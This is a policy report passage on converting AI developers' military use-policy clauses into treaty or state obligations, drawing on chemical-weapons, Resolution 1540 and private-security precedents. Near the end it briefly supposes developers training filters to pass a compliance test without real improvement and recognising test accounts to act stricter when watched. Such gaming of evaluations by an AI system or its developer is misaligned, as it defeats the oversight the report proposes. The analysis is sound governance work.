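States could copy the wording of a use policy into a treaty. They could also agree to make their developers adopt and enforce certain clauses. A state accused of letting its companies cause harm could also cite the clauses, and the companies' enforcement of them, as evidence of due diligence.

Five questions help to compare these options: whether the rule is definite, whether it binds the state's own forces, whether the developer or the state can change it alone, whether anyone can notice a breach, and whether a breach has a consequence. This test is original to this report and based on the points at which military clauses have failed in practice. No court or treaty prescribes it, and governments could reasonably dispute the answers given here.

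### Copying a clause into a treaty

The two limits that Anthropic refused to drop are short enough to fit into a treaty article. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, noted that the weapons limit matched the description of autonomous weapons in the UN's December 2025 draft, although Anthropic had not publicly cited the UN talks. They thought that if Anthropic gave in, other suppliers might decide that responsible design was bad for business, and the talks could lose momentum towards a binding instrument.

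Anthropic did not give in, and the talks in Geneva still ended in November without a mandate for binding rules. This suggests that a supplier's example has little influence on governments that don't want a treaty, though it doesn't refute the argument, since the outcome might have been worse if Anthropic had given in.

The surveillance limit would make a poor treaty article because it protects only Americans. As Dorsey and colleagues pointed out, it presumably allows mass surveillance of everybody else, so other governments would have little reason to sign it. They might sign a version that protected all populations, but that would forbid much of what large intelligence agencies do. The United States would not accept the narrow version from Anthropic and would be even less likely to accept this one.

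The clauses are also too vague for a treaty. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on such policies, described "significant confusion" about military uses. A company can work with a vague clause because it decides what the clause means. Under a treaty, each army would make that decision for itself, so "mass" surveillance or an "autonomous" weapon would mean different things in different countries.

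Copying these clauses into a treaty would help most by making it harder for one side to change the rule alone. A developer can rewrite its use policy, and the Pentagon can press a supplier to amend a contract in private. Amending a treaty requires the agreement of other states. A state can usually withdraw, but it has to do so openly and often has to wait out a notice period. A treaty would also bind each member state's own forces, and other member states could demand that a violator stop and make amends.

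A treaty that copied the wording of these clauses would still need a way to detect violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how a ban on states can provide one. It forbids its members to develop, hold or use chemical weapons, and WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a guide for student delegates, describes how compliance is checked. Members regularly declare relevant sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects them. A member can also request a "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects, and the OPCW can investigate alleged attacks with the help of a network of independent laboratories.

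The convention's record is good but uneven. By July 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, probably because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and the accused state might retaliate with its own request. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. Investigators attributed several attacks to its air force, and in 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights, a mild penalty given what Syria had done.

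A chemical attack leaves traces in soil and blood that a laboratory can analyse, but the wreckage of a truck hit by a drone looks much the same whether an officer or an AI model chose the target.

### Making states regulate their developers

The Chemical Weapons Convention also deals with private companies, and this part of it is a closer model for use policies. The convention places duties on companies only through governments. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that each member must pass criminal laws and make sure that people under its jurisdiction use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes.

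Phosgene, for example, was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A factory that makes more than 30 tonnes of it in a year reports this to a national authority. The government passes the information to the OPCW, whose inspectors may visit the factory to check the declaration. The company supplies most of the information, as an AI developer would, but it knows that inspectors may verify it.

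Many governments have been slow to pass the necessary laws. OPCW (2019) counted 155 of 193 members with implementing legislation, of which 122 had covered all the basic measures. OPCW (2022) counted 158 with legislation, but still only 122 with complete legislation. This left 71 members with incomplete laws or none, twenty-five years after the convention took effect. These figures depend on governments' own reports. Some governments gave answers that conflicted with their earlier ones, largely because they had kept poor records, and OPCW staff had to read the laws to correct the answers.

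Incomplete membership would matter less for AI models that run on their developers' computers than for chemical plants, which can operate almost anywhere. So few countries have a leading AI developer that good laws in the United States and China would already cover most of the strongest models.

In April 2004, the UN Security Council took a faster route than a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. Its *Resolution 1540 (2004)* bound every UN member at once. The resolution requires states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or from helping anyone else to do so. States must also control related materials, which include technology, and the resolution calls on them to inform industry of its obligations.

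The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This excludes government laboratories and contractors working lawfully for them. Other treaties restrict what governments may do with these weapons, which the resolution does not alter. The resolution was easier to agree on because it required the Council's five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, to restrain non-state actors rather than themselves.

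Most of what is known about the resolution's effect concerns paperwork. Governments had submitted 539 national reports by August 2025, according to the United Nations. By that November, 39 states had produced 48 voluntary action plans, according to a later UN report. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that 157 states have named a contact person. It also mentions vacancies in the group of experts that supports the resolution's committee. Council members wanted these filled before a full review in 2027. The published numbers don't show how many weapons plots the laws have stopped. The resolution also sets no penalty for a state that ignores it. The Council would have to agree on one, and any permanent member could veto it.

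Resolution 1540 arguably already covers some misuse of AI. A company that knowingly let a customer use its model to design a biological weapon would be helping to develop one, which the resolution requires every state to prohibit. But few criminal laws would treat a company as an accomplice if its filter failed by accident. The resolution's duty to control technology might fill this gap, but it applies only to technology that a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers. A government that wanted to require filters would therefore do better to write a specific law, and governments that wanted filters required everywhere would need more specific international wording.

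The 2027 review would be a natural occasion to propose some. At a Council meeting in August 2025, South Korea asked the committee to keep up with emerging technology and to consider whether its template for assessing national laws, last revised in 2017, was still adequate, according to the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*. UNODA reports that AI was also a central topic when export officials and companies from Japan and the Philippines met in Manila in March 2026.

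This approach does well on most of the five questions. States can define a narrow clause precisely, and a developer could no longer delete it. A state that repealed its law would be breaking a promise to other states. The developer can often detect a breach on its own service, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't look for breaches. But a duty to regulate private users doesn't restrict the state's own forces.

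### Enforcement as evidence of due diligence

A state could also cite its developers' clauses to defend its own conduct, without any new treaty on AI. If someone used an American model to develop a pathogen and released it in Brazil, Brazil might accuse the United States of failing to prevent this. The US government could reply that the developer had banned such work, run filters and closed suspicious accounts.

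Brazil would first have to identify a duty that the United States had breached. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, partly because they must protect the right to life, and that they must investigate and prosecute people responsible for AI systems that cause deaths. It also argues that developers could not plead that the technology was too complex to predict, because going ahead despite a grave risk should increase their responsibility. The argument is plausible when the victims live in the state that failed to regulate, but it is harder to make for Brazilians, because governments disagree about how far human rights duties extend to people abroad. Brazil would probably also rely on the older principle that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm another state.

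If a court accepted that a duty existed, both the developer's conduct and the government's would matter. Brazil would ask whether American law required the filters, whether any official had tested them, and what the authorities did with the warnings they received. A use policy that nobody enforced would be weak evidence for the United States, and might hurt its case by showing that the danger was well known. The Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic would be awkward but not decisive, since the disputed limits never included a ban on biological weapons.

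The logistics company DHL shows how private rules can help a state meet its duty. It screens shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and European sanctions lists, audits itself, and discusses possible violations with regulators. In March 2026 its head of trade law explained the system to UN officials working on Resolution 1540. A government could fairly cite such a company's work as part of its own effort. But DHL also has a financial incentive, because violating sanctions or export controls can lead to heavy fines. AI developers face no comparable fine for failing to enforce most of their use policies.

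Private security offers the best precedent for armies that buy from private companies. In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square. A year later, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document, an initiative of Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It restates the existing duties of states that hire such companies, states where the companies work, and states where they are based. It also lists good practices, such as checking a company's past conduct, writing the law of war into its contract, and ending the contract if the company breaks it. The document is not binding, although many of the duties it restates are.

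Private security companies got their own code of conduct in 2010, and more than 700 had signed it by 2013. That year governments, companies and civil society groups set up an association in Geneva to certify and monitor companies and handle complaints. It can suspend or expel members. Far fewer companies joined the association than had signed the code, presumably because signing had required nothing of them.

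Customers and legislators gave the code much of its force. Switzerland passed a law requiring security companies that work abroad from Swiss territory to join the code, and the US State Department made membership of the association a condition of its main contract for guarding diplomats. A company that lost its membership could therefore lose business. Dorsey and colleagues similarly recommend that contracts for military AI clearly state which uses are permitted, which are forbidden, and how each side will oversee them.

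The Montreux approach depends on a customer who wants the restrictions. The State Department wanted guards who would not shoot civilians, because such killings damaged American diplomacy. The Pentagon, by contrast, wants AI suppliers to drop their limits, and has been under orders since January 2026 to ask for this. Another government could still use the approach, for example by buying only from developers that keep a ban on autonomous weapons, but its purchases would have to be large to compete with American contracts.

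Due diligence also does poorly on the five questions. "Reasonable" effort is a flexible standard. The developer can change its policy at any time, and the state can relax its supervision, although either would weaken a later defence. Other countries will usually notice a failure only after somebody has been hurt. Due diligence concerns private persons, so it adds nothing when the state's own army uses the model, because the army's conduct is already the state's.

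### Two draft articles

The following two articles are invented examples. No government has proposed them in these words.

> *On biological weapons.* Each state shall require companies that offer AI models from its territory to forbid private users from working on biological weapons, block such work, and report serious attempts to a national authority.

> *On autonomous weapons.* No state shall use an AI model in a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

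| | Biological weapons article | Autonomous weapons article |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule definite? | Mostly, but some legitimate research looks similar | Partly: how much must a human do? |
| Does it bind the state's own forces? | No | Yes |
| Can one party change it alone? | The developer cannot; the state would have to break or leave the treaty | The state would have to break or leave the treaty, but it could stretch "human action" |
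| Can anyone notice a breach? | Often, on a developer's own service | Rarely, because the army holds the records |
| Does a breach have a consequence? | Closed accounts, national penalties and claims by other states | Claims by other states, if they can prove it |

Suppose a student with no connection to any laboratory asks a hosted model how to make a bird flu virus spread between people. The developer's filter blocks the answer. The student tries again in different words, and the repeated flags lead a reviewer to read the conversations and report them. The developer, the police and every foreign government want to stop the student. If the developer had switched off its filter to save money, a regulator could find out by sending the same request.

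Suppose an army releases twenty drones over a desert road and they destroy a convoy. Another state suspects that a model chose the vehicles. The army replies that an officer approved each one. The proof is in the control system's logs, which are secret. A captured drone might contain a model, but this would not show which mode the operator had selected that day. Even if the logs were released and showed an officer approving twenty targets in eight seconds, the two states could still disagree about whether the officer or the model had chosen them.

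The biological weapons article could also use the older definition in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes. Some doubt would remain, because legitimate research can resemble weapons work, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. The article would need a rule on vetted access for researchers, or every member state would write its own.

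A treaty would also need a standard for how well filters must block prohibited requests, since no filter catches them all. States could agree on a minimum test score, but developers might then train their filters to pass the test without becoming much better at stopping real attempts. Requiring developers to use the best available methods would be harder to game but less definite.

The article on biological weapons does better in the table partly because it requires so little of governments. They already want to keep private individuals from making such weapons, so they would give up nothing by signing. The article would not cover either of the uses that Anthropic refused to allow. A weakly enforced treaty on a disputed subject may be worth more than an enforceable one on a subject where everyone already agrees.

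The Biological Weapons Convention gives reasons both to worry about the autonomous weapons article and to want it. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining. But hardly any government today openly claims a right to biological weapons, and a ban on autonomous weapons could have a similar effect. Military lawyers in many countries would advise their commanders to follow it, and an engineer asked to build a forbidden system could cite the ban, which would be stronger than an employer's use policy.

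States could make compliance with the autonomous weapons article easier to check by requiring armies to record each human approval and to show the records to inspectors after a suspicious attack. The US Senate committee's draft defence bill would already require the Pentagon to keep records of how weapons choose targets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may cover sensitive equipment during an inspection as long as it answers the inspectors' concern in some other way. Protecting sensitive details in targeting records would be much harder, because the information that proves a person approved the attack may also reveal what the army's sensors can see, which an army would be reluctant to show a potential enemy.

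### The government as customer and regulator

A government that buys AI for its army has a conflict of interest when it regulates the seller. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) argues that contract negotiations now settle the most important questions about AI's use, including whether it may kill without human oversight. The article contrasts this with nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research, which have imperfect but binding international rules. But turning contract terms into law would give control over them to the same government that is trying to remove them.

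*The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, gives a further reason for caution. Anthropic helped make the case that frontier AI was powerful enough to need controls like those on dangerous weapons technology. The US government then used the same reasoning to argue that a private company should not decide how to use it. Similarly, if a treaty required states to supervise their developers closely, a government could use its new powers over a developer's safeguards to demand weaker ones.

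Treating private users and the army separately avoids much of this problem. A treaty could require clauses only for private users' work on weapons that the state has already renounced, where the government gains nothing from a weak rule. Rules for the army would then bind it directly and not depend on a supplier's willingness to confront it. Governments can also give the task to a body outside the defence ministry, as many have done under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This protects against pressure from the ministry, but not against a president who orders every agency to follow the same policy, as Trump did in June 2026.

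Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concluded that other governments should act. It took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. That is a good reason for those governments to want a treaty, but it also makes it doubtful that the United States would join one.

The Wire objects to leaving such choices to the companies. When Anthropic trains a model to refuse autonomous targeting, its safety staff make a judgment about the use of force that states used to make when they negotiated treaties, and they make it "without democratic mandate, judicial review, or treaty obligation". A treaty that required developers to adopt particular clauses would meet most of this objection, because governments would decide what to forbid and the companies would only have to carry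 out their decisions.

### Whether rivals would believe a company

Neither the United States nor China would accept statistics from the other's AI developers, such as Anthropic or Moonshot, as proof that the other government was keeping its promises. A company has commercial reasons to look strict, and its government could order it to keep quiet about exceptions. *Anthropic's line in the sand*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), urges Anthropic to explain how the US military used its technology in the Iran war, or to investigate and publish the results, as Microsoft did over Israel's use of its technology. Publication would help the public, but Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's logs, and a rival government would doubt its findings.

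For models that anyone can use online, other states could check a company's claims independently. An international body could open ordinary accounts, send a secret set of forbidden requests and count how many the model answers. It would need no access to the developer's offices or to classified systems. The OPCW already does something similar with its laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests before they can analyse samples from a suspected attack. The testers would need legal permission, since developers' terms generally forbid such requests, and they would have to keep the requests from leaking to people who wanted the answers.

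A developer might recognise the test accounts and treat them more strictly than others. The body could make this difficult by changing its accounts and buying access through resellers. It still couldn't tell whether the developer reported serious attempts to the authorities, so inspectors would have to examine some records at the company. None of this would work for an army's private copy of a model, because outsiders can't send requests to it.

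### Models that anyone can download

Developers cannot control downloaded copies of their models, so the biological weapons article would fail for open-weight models if it covered only how companies run their services. States could instead regulate the release, requiring developers to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons with its safeguards removed before publishing the weights, and to withhold them if the model scored too high. Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, though this may not be enough by itself, since Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill after Moonshot tried this.

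No treaty could recall the models that people have already downloaded. A rule on releases would also need almost every country with a capable developer to join, because a model published in one country is available in the others within hours. Resolution 1540 has an advantage because it already binds China and the United States, and the Security Council could extend it without waiting for ratifications if no permanent member objected. A ban on autonomous weapons would depend less on every country joining, since it would restrain each army that accepted it even if others refused, though few armies may want to accept it if others don't.
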